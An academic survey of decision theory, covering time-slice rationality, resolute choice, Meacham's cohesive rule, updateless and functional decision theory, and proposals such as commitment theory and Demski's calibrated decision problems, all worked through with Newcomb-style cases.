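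Hedden still has to explain what is wrong with Frank. He accepts Evidential Uniqueness, so at most one of Frank's opinions can fit his evidence. He replaces conditionalization with ur-prior conditionalization, using the same prior for everyone. This rule agrees with ordinary conditionalization when a person only gains evidence, and it also covers forgetting. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* objects that a person's attitudes can justify conflicting bodies of evidence, in which case the rule gives her no clear instruction.

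Sarah Moss, who named the approach "time-slice epistemology", also holds that a person's present mental state fully determines whether that person is rational. Moss would reinterpret conditionalization as a rule about a single time, and thinks it naive to read it literally as a rule about what to believe later given what one believed earlier.

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, take a middle position. They agree that there is no general rational pressure to cohere with one's earlier credences, since groups also do badly when their members' credences don't cohere. But they think the pressure exists in particular cases.

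### Norms for how minds change

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) grants that a person's present mental states determine what attitudes she ought to have at that moment, but he denies that this is all there is to rationality. He thinks Hedden makes a mistake like that of Zeno, who argued that an arrow never moves because it doesn't move at any instant. Someone can violate the command "Don't move!" only over an interval, and the same may be true of norms for reasoning.

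In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie loves to break promises but superstitiously keeps any she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to a friend's party. The friend starts to form the belief that she will come, but he forgets the date at the instant he finishes forming it. His evidence at that instant suggests she won't come. Podgorski thinks the friend was still rational to form the belief, because otherwise he would have had to ignore good evidence while he had it.

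Hedden has replied that there may be norms for reasoning, but only derivative ones, on which good reasoning is whatever tends to satisfy the requirements for each moment. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book, Lenman (2017) imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and decisions at random but, by coincidence, always has exactly the ones she ought to have. If reasoning is only a means to that result, she doesn't need it, but she is surely not rational. Lenman adds that time-slices suit practical reason even less well than belief, since people want good lives and a good world, and both extend over time. This point is weaker, because an agent who chooses one act at a time can still care about her whole life.

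Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, describes a man with firm views about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, involuntarily forgets it completely, and remains as confident as before. This is a standard example of irrationality, but his beliefs may fit the evidence he still has. Carr also imagines someone whose beliefs change at random every minute. She says she comes from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. If her beliefs are coherent at each moment, a time-slice theorist has to call her ideally rational.

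Hedden could say that she violates his rule unless her evidence changes too. Carr and Podgorski both reply that this depends on what evidence is. If it consists of what she believes or knows, it changes along with her beliefs. If it consists only of her present experiences, there is too little of it to support most of what anyone believes.

Schwarz argues that norms for how beliefs change needn't mention personal identity. In one case, a coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, an experimenter puts a sleeping woman in one of 100 identical rooms and splits her friend Pedro into 99 duplicates, who fill the others. If it lands tails, the experimenter splits her instead and leaves Pedro single. When she wakes, she can tell that she isn't Pedro or one of his duplicates. That is true of the person in one room out of 100 after heads, and in 99 out of 100 after tails. On her present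 evidence alone, heads and tails are therefore equally likely, since 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99.

Schwarz thinks the agent's credence in heads should stay at 0.99, because she has learned nothing unexpected. A norm can govern how one belief state develops into another whether or not people survive being split. It also doesn't require the later person to know what the earlier one believed, just as a rule for how a process should run doesn't require information about the first stage to be available at the last.

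These cases make it plausible that some norms apply across time, but these norms concern retaining and using information. None of them requires an agent to keep to a plan after she learns something that makes another act look better. On Podgorski's account, the friend who forgot the date may have to revise his belief once he has had time to respond. An agent looking into a transparent box has had time to respond, but she has gained information rather than lost it. Even if Hedden is wrong about belief, defenders of resolute choice still need a separate argument for it.

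### Flattering stories

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, asks why people who keep undoing their own choices look irrational if no norm forbids it. Paying a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back, looks foolish, but Doody uses a pair of game shows to illustrate that similar losses can look innocent.

- In one show, a contestant slightly prefers a beach holiday to a skiing holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday, then has a change of heart and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher.
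- In the other, she prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise. There is a 5/6 chance that the ranch holiday is in box B, so she puts the voucher there. It turns out to be in box A, and she takes box A without the voucher.

She gives up $50 in both shows, and each choice could be rational when she makes it. In the beach example, she need only have thought her preference at least as likely to last as to change. But only her change of heart looks irrational. According to Doody, this is because she could have hidden it by taking the beach holiday with the voucher, but could not have hidden her bad luck with the boxes. People depend on one another and want to seem like reliable partners, so they acquire a lasting desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. Someone who needlessly spoils her story fails to serve a desire she has at that moment.

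This could explain much of the appeal of resolute choice without giving earlier plans any authority of their own. But it gives someone who cares only about money, like most of the agents discussed in these debates, no reason to keep to a plan. Doody advises against fully trusting intuitions about such agents, since people may judge them as if they had ordinary human desires.

### DiGiovanni against updateless theory

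Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless decision theory. He treats the agent before she sees the transparent boxes and the agent afterwards as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. The later one decides only what to do now, and she should do what is best from her own perspective. If their choices together lead to a sure loss, the loss results from two agents' decisions, and perhaps neither could prevent it alone.

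The earlier self should bind the later one to take only the left-hand box if she can. Ordinary decision theory already recommends this, so the recommendation doesn't support updatelessness. But merely intending that the later self take one box neither binds nor obliges the later self to do so, just as announcing support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

One might object that some time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it, so no one could act rationally if intentions had no authority. DiGiovanni answers that usually either nothing relevant changes in between or the intention already settles what happens. One might also object that people do get their later selves to act against their inclinations, as when they make themselves go to the gym. He thinks this works because the later self has some motive to comply, such as the dream of getting fit.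 But he finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes once they are open in front of him.

He gives a similar answer to Carlsmith's question of why the hitchhiker shouldn't simply pay, without a bomb on her arm to force her. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who cares about her daughter's survival as much as her daughter does, finds her and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. It would be odd to ask why the mother doesn't just burn it. To a time-slice theorist, it is equally odd to ask why the hitchhiker's later self doesn't just pay.

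DiGiovanni accepts that convincing oneself of updatelessness may be useful in advance. But some people apply it where no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind the later one. This happens in anthropic problems, where people reason from the fact that they exist, because nobody was around to make plans before knowing whether she would exist. It also happens when updateless agents set aside mathematical facts they have always known. He worries that people who overestimate what their intentions can do will suffer the disadvantages of a commitment without its benefits.

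This is a serious problem for anyone who defends a plan by saying that the agent would once have wished to bind herself to it. It affects the usual reading of Meacham's rule, that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do at the very start. If there was no such start, a defender of the rule can still use an ur-prior but has to justify it some other way, for instance by the rule's verdicts.

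Time-slice rationality doesn't settle which kind of dependence matters. A comment on DiGiovanni's essay describes a time-slice version of functional decision theory. This version recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem when the box is opaque, but it recommends taking both boxes when they are transparent and refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging.

### Testing the theories

Hedden stated his two claims for attitudes in the article, but in the book he applied them to rationality in general, including choices. EDT and CDT satisfy both claims. An agent who follows either theory uses only her present credences and utilities, and she predicts her own later choices as she would predict anyone else's.

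Resolute choice violates both Synchronicity and Impartiality, because it requires the agent to follow her own earlier plans but not other people's. One could instead require her to follow the plans she *now believes* she made. Doody notes that such a norm concerns only the present, so it satisfies Synchronicity. It still violates Impartiality, because she needn't follow a plan she believes a stranger made.

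Meacham's original formula violates Synchronicity if "initial" refers to the agent's first credences and utilities. It also makes what she should choose depend on her personal identity. Suppose the first thing Lefty sees in Los Angeles is a pair of transparent boxes, set up by the stingy 99% predictor, and the left-hand box is empty. If she is Pre, her first credences left open what the boxes contain, so under the evidential version she should take only the empty box. If she is a new person, her first credences already reflect seeing that the box is empty, so she should take both.

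His second formula satisfies Synchronicity, since it uses only Lefty's present utilities and her present beliefs about what her first credences were. But these are beliefs about *her own* past, so she still has to consider whether she is Pre. Let x be her credence that she is. Taking only the left-hand box scores $990,000x, and taking both scores $11,000x + $1,000(1 − x). On this formula, she should take only the left-hand box, which is empty, if x is above about 0.1%. It seems wrong that a slight doubt about the metaphysics of survival should cost her $1,000.

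An ur-prior removes this difficulty, because it need not be anyone's past state of mind. Hedden can hardly object to using one, since his own rule for belief does. Dai's updateless agent also satisfies Synchronicity if its prior is still stored in its program. (Hedden suggests that where simplicity and other epistemic values conflict, the ideal prior may be a whole set of probability functions. Meacham's rule would then need a way to rank strategies when the functions disagree, for example about how generous predictors are.)

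But even with an ur-prior and present utilities, Meacham's rule can violate Impartiality when there are several choices. Under the rule, Professor Procrastinate should accept the invitation even though he expects not to write the article. If instead he would do his own part but expects a co-author not to do hers, the rule implies that he should decline, because her conduct isn't part of his strategy and so his expectation counts. He has the same grounds for pessimism in both cases, which differ only in whose later conduct he is pessimistic about.

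Meacham's global rule treats the two cases alike because a global strategy covers everyone. But it requires the professor to accept in both cases, as though the co-author were sure to do her part too.

| Rule | Synchronicity | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| EDT and CDT | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Resolute choice | Violated | Violated |
| Resolute choice, limited to plans the agent believes she made | Satisfied | Violated |
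| Cohesive rule with first credences and utilities | Violated | Violated |
| Meacham's second formula with first credences | Satisfied | Violated |
| Cohesive rule with an ur-prior and present utilities | Satisfied | Violated in some sequences of choices |
| Global cohesive rule | Satisfied | Satisfied |

### An objection that doesn't depend on time

DiGiovanni would still object to the global rule. He thinks winning must mean winning from the agent's own perspective, and an agent who can see what is in the boxes is no longer uncertain about them. A policy of taking only the left-hand box makes the most money according to the prior, but he thinks a defender who appeals to this assumes that the prior is the right standpoint.

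This objection requires more than Hedden's two claims. Those claims limit which facts can bear on what an agent should do, but they don't determine how she should combine her present credences, utilities and standards of evidence. She could use these to choose the act with the highest expected utility now, or the act that the best strategy prescribes. To rule out the second method, a critic needs a further principle, such as the one behind the objection to Bomb, that someone who knows what each act will bring her should choose the act with the best outcome for her.

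Hedden's internalism gives the critic some support. Under his rule for belief, an agent conditionalizes the ur-prior on all her evidence. A defender of Meacham's rule can accept this for belief, but she ranks strategies by the ur-prior alone and uses the evidence only to determine which part of the best strategy applies. She therefore has to explain why seeing an empty box should fully determine what the agent believes about the box, but not whether taking it is worthwhile.

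She would have to explain this even for an agent without a past, such as a robot just switched on in front of an empty left-hand box and $1,000. The robot has made no plan and will make only this one choice. With an ur-prior and the stingy 99% predictor, the evidential version of Meacham's rule still favours leaving the $1,000. EDT and CDT favour taking it, so they differ from Meacham's rule on what is rational at a single moment.

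## 2018–2026: whether judging plans and judging acts are rival theories

Meacham's rule and the standard theories disagree about whether the robot in front of the empty box should take the $1,000. Some philosophers think the conflict disappears once we separate the question of what to do now from the question of what kind of decision-maker to be. Others think the two questions must have matching answers, so one side must be wrong about the robot.

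### Decision theories as treatments in an experiment

Greene suggests testing decision theories roughly as a pharmacologist tests drugs. The theorist first uses thought experiments to work out how well each theory's followers fare, and only then looks for underlying principles. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it is designed to tie rationality closely to doing well, whatever formula for expected utility this requires.

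He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name "heads" or "tails" and told them they would win a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory treats the two ways of matching as equally good, so under it players can only guess at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

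In Newcomb's problem, varying people's acts while holding the prediction fixed favours two-boxing, whereas varying the theories they follow favours one-boxing. Greene adds that an evidential decision theorist could record the average return from each act without holding the prediction fixed. This would measure correlation, which is what she cares about, rather than effect. He concludes that causal decision theorists can favour one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning, by asking about the effects of following a theory instead of the effects of an act.

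Rationality depends on what an agent believes, while an experiment measures what actually happens. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is only very confident in the predictor, and her confidence doesn't establish who gets rich. Greene therefore imagines a world in which the agent's credences match the real chances and she has unlimited capacity to calculate. He also excludes payoffs that depend on which theory she follows as such. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, this would no more discredit the theory than poisoning the patients in a trial would discredit a flu drug. Newcomb's problem is a fair test because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason for taking it. For the same reason, Greene rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality.

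He finds it just as misleading to say that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself. Satan's Apple is designed so that each act on the way to disaster is the most effective one available. Someone who judges only acts should accept, without looking for an excuse, that Eve is rational but still ends in disaster.

The method also yields advice in Death in Damascus, where CDT is unstable. If Death almost always predicts correctly, almost all followers of every theory die, and no theory has an advantage. If one city is more pleasant, a better theory recommends that the man go there, because his last day will be nicer. If he can pay $1 to choose the city by a coin toss that Death can't predict, he should, since half of those who pay survive.

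### Greene's verdict on Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

Greene's experiment starts when the agent could first adopt a decision theory and counts all the effects of adopting it. Gauthier's 1986 proposal falls short because it leaves open when to judge plans. McClennen's proposal falls short because it helps only agents who know of the prediction in advance. Gauthier's later test for keeping commitments does well when success depends on giving assurances, but badly when success depends on making threats.

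Meacham's rule doesn't require a warning, but Greene rejects its evidential version because of the smoking gene case and doubts its causal version because an ur-prior has no date. Shrinking the large prize can also change the causal version's verdict on Newcomb's problem, although people who follow a one-boxing theory would still do best. Greene finds none of the three theories fully satisfactory and suggests that functional decision theory might avoid the problem with dates. Treating a strategy as a lasting trait of the agent would also avoid that problem, and would bring Meacham's rule close to Greene's own starting point.

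Sjölander makes a similar comparison from the standpoint of an official who could get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education. The official ranks theories by the average utility that would result. Let *x* be the small prize in Newcomb's problem and *z* the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT then has the higher average if

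Δ < *x*/*z*

With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001, so EDT does better if the switch would raise that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a predictor that relies only on people's age, sex and education might be very accurate about the population as it is and still not respond to the switch. Δ would then be zero, and CDT would do better. The argument "why ain'cha rich?" therefore depends on what the predictor responds to, not only on how often it is right.

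Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. He claims only that the rational act in a given problem is one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem.

### Acts and policies as separate questions

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that such comparisons often confuse the standard an act must meet to be right with the procedure a person should use to decide. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but to do that she should follow advice such as not bringing out her queen too early. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. MacAskill thinks the defenders of functional decision theory are mostly looking for the best procedure, so their theory is "not playing the same game".

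MacAskill proposes to answer both questions with "Global CDT", under which the right act, character or set of rules is whichever maximizes expected utility. A person in a prisoner's dilemma may then be right to defect even though the right character to have is a cooperative one, for instance because others can tell what she is like and treat her accordingly. He doesn't regard this as "rational irrationality", because the rational disposition to cooperate is a different thing from the irrational act of cooperating.

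He doubts that the question about procedures has a neat answer. Suppose a parent wonders which theory a daughter should follow when she meets boxes filled by long-dead predictors. A parent who doesn't know what the opaque boxes hold should hope that she follows EDT, while one who does know should hope that she follows CDT. In practice, nobody could apply either theory to every decision, so the best procedure for a person consists mostly of rules of thumb.

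Separating the questions doesn't remove the disagreement with Meacham, though, because Global CDT and his rule still give incompatible verdicts on what an agent should do now. Under Global CDT, an agent looking into the transparent boxes should take both, even though it would be better to be someone who wouldn't. Under Meacham's rule, she should leave the $1,000.

### Commitment theory

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed another reconciliation in July 2026. Under this proposal, decision theory covers which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" covers how people should get their future selves to choose otherwise.

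Schmied begins with blackmail. A near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. He loses something by making the threat, so he makes it only if he expects her to pay. Everyone agrees that she should commit herself in advance to refusing, if she can. Schmied suggests generalizing this into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit oneself to beforehand.

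Someone who keeps this commitment acts as functional decision theory recommends, but she needn't regard her acts as rational. In Schmied's version of Bomb, she sees the bomb, badly wants to live, and takes the box anyway out of loyalty to her past self. He compares the commitment to telling oneself at night to get up early. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment when keeping it means dying.

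Schmied describes Meacham's rule as the closest academic relative of functional decision theory. But he thinks it has an unnecessary drawback, because it applies to acts and so implies that burning to death is rational. He also prefers his proposal to Global CDT, which he thinks fails in counterfactual mugging when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Once the agent knows the fact and assesses dispositions in light of it, no disposition can gain anything from the possibility that the fact was different.

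Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but whether it is good depends on when the agent judges it. A commenter objects that it would cover only what she learns after making it, because her present decision theory would count a more sweeping commitment as worse. A causal decision theorist would exempt predictions that already exist, such as her great-grandfather's about the boxes in the attic. Schmied replies that hardly anyone needs to worry about such cases, since nobody has been predicting people in enough detail for the difference to matter. That may be true in practice, but commitment theory still isn't equivalent to a theory under which she should take one box in the attic.

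The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's essay, thinks that CDT is right about which act is rational and functional decision theory is right about which algorithm for making decisions is rational. He takes Newcomb's problem to show that the rational algorithm needn't produce the rational act, though people expect it to. He compares this to the conflict between judging each act by its results, as act utilitarians do, and judging acts by the rules they follow, as rule utilitarians do.

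The comparison with ethics doesn't require separating the two questions. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* addresses the worry "What if everybody did that?" by still evaluating acts but changing the decision theory used to choose them. Schmied doesn't accept Easwaran's settlement either. He points out that defenders of functional and updateless theories do claim that the seemingly irrational act is correct, and he agrees. He offers commitment theory as an easier position for sceptics to accept, though he believes a full account of rationality can't avoid metaphysics.

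### Demski on which agents fit a problem

Abram Demski rejected this kind of reconciliation in 2026, partly because he thinks philosophers usually describe decision problems too narrowly. They often describe only a *decision-point*, which consists of an agent's beliefs and values at one moment and the acts open to her. That may be enough for a person giving advice, but someone designing a decision-maker also needs to know how it would get into that position.

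For Demski, a decision *procedure* is a function from decision-points to acts. A decision *problem* is a process, possibly involving chance, that takes a procedure and produces a complete course of events. The process can depend on what the procedure would do at various decision-points, including imaginary ones, but not on how the procedure works. The transparent boxes case is a decision problem in this sense, because the predictor fills the boxes based on what the agent would do on seeing each possible content.

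This definition lets Demski ask whether a particular agent could face the problem as described. A problem is *calibrated* for an agent if her credences at each decision-point match the frequencies that result when she goes through it. In one version, her credence in A after observing O must equal P(A | O), where P gives the probabilities that the whole process produces when it includes her procedure.

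The smoking gene may fail this test. Suppose a fifth of the population smokes, and 60% of smokers carry the gene but only 10% of non-smokers do. Then 20% of people carry the gene. If everyone followed CDT and enjoyed smoking, everyone would smoke, and only 20% of smokers would carry the gene. If an agent knows she belongs to such a population but still thinks 60% of its smokers carry the gene, she is misinformed. Sjölander likewise notes that the gene can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT. Demski thinks it is unfair to blame a theory for bad results in a problem its followers couldn't face with accurate beliefs.

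The transparent-box problem passes the test. Agents who would take both boxes usually see an empty left-hand box, and agents who would take only the left-hand box usually see a full one, but both can have accurate beliefs about what they see. If we judge procedures by their average results in problems calibrated in this way, the updateless procedure is best for each problem.

Demski also describes a stricter requirement, which applies to every occasion when the agent has a given state of mind, including those the predictor only imagines. An agent who is certain that the box is full is then miscalibrated, because the predictor may imagine her having that certainty when the box is empty. She should think only that the box *appears* full and that she may be imaginary. Her present evidence can then give her a reason to leave the $1,000, so a theory that uses all her evidence can do well too.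 Demski prefers the first requirement because it seems to cover more problems, but he admits that the two might be equally general.

The causal theorist David Lewis gave a reason not to restrict decision theory to calibrated problems. He accepted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind might never face a Newcomb problem, but thought that a less self-aware person could still need advice about one. Demski replies that a designer wouldn't build in such a flaw, but concedes that real agents are often miscalibrated and that a realistic theory would need to explain how they learn.

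The updateless procedure also has a drawback, which Demski acknowledges. Each calibrated problem has a best updateless procedure, but no single procedure is best for all of them, because the right policy depends on the probabilities with which the problem begins. The agent has to supply these probabilities as her prior, whereas EDT needs only her present beliefs, values and options, and CDT needs those plus causal information. Demski thinks the drawback is small for an agent who already has a prior, but that what the prior should be, including which mathematical truths it should contain, is a serious question for real agents. He suggests treating the prior as part of the agent's present state of mind, alongside her updated beliefs.

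Some people would give different answers for humans and for AI systems. In a comment under MacAskill's essay, Dai argues that a person may reasonably care more about herself than about a simulated copy, which updateless theory doesn't allow. But it seems to Dai that there is no sense in designing an AI with such selfish values.

### What an average can settle

Suppose 2,000 people face the transparent boxes with the stingy 99% predictor. Of these, 1,000 would take only the left-hand box and 1,000 would take both. The table shows the expected results.

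| | Would take the left-hand box only | Would take both |
|---|---|---|
| See a full box | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,001,000 each |
| See an empty box | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In each of the first two rows, the people who take both boxes get $1,000 more, but they do far worse on average because so few of them see a full box. Someone who has already looked knows which row she is in. The average is relevant to her choice only if she should still give weight to how likely she was to end up in that row, and Meacham's critics deny that she should.

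Demski states this assumption explicitly in another comment under the same essay. Updateless theory "gets the most utility" in the sense that its policy has the highest expected value by the agent's own prior. He compares someone who sees the bomb to a gambler who complains about losing a bet with excellent odds. But the gambler has already lost her stake, while the person looking at the bomb can still choose the other box. That person can agree that the policy was a good bet and still ask why they have to keep following it.

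Greene's experiments have the same limitation. He counts outcomes from the time when the agent could adopt a theory, before the prediction is made, but a critic can count from the time when the agent chooses. Greene thinks it would be odd for rationality to hold people back once we have excluded false beliefs, lack of ability and bad luck. A two-boxer can answer that the empty box is bad luck, since it was already empty when she had to choose. The experiments do show which theory a designer should prefer if she knows what predictors her agents will meet, but someone who judges only acts can accept that result.

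### Choices that work against one another

Demski also argues, without relying on averages, that good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against one another, because he thinks an agent is, at its core, a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, much as an animal's teeth suit its food. One way to make this precise is to say that a procedure fails if another would be better by the agent's preferences at one or more decision-points and worse at none.

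This test rules out taking the whole of Satan's apple, because at every offer Eve would rather refuse every piece than take them all. But it also rules out every other selection, since none is best. The test would need something like Meacham's "near enough" convention to allow Eve to stop.

With the transparent boxes, the test may not favour leaving the $1,000. If the agent cares only about the money she will get in the situation she can see, she prefers taking both boxes whether the left-hand one is full or empty. Changing her procedure would make her worse off by her preferences at both decision-points. A conflict arises only if she still cares, when she sees an empty box, about how she would have fared had it been full, or if we include her preferences before she looked. A time-slice theorist can treat her earlier self as a separate decision-maker with no authority over the later one.

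Demski's own account allows this reply. He tentatively proposes representing what an agent might care about as a kind of moral uncertainty that all her decisions share. If she cares about how she fares in the real world in particular, how the coin actually landed can affect her values as well as her beliefs. She may then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without any of her decisions conflicting with the others.
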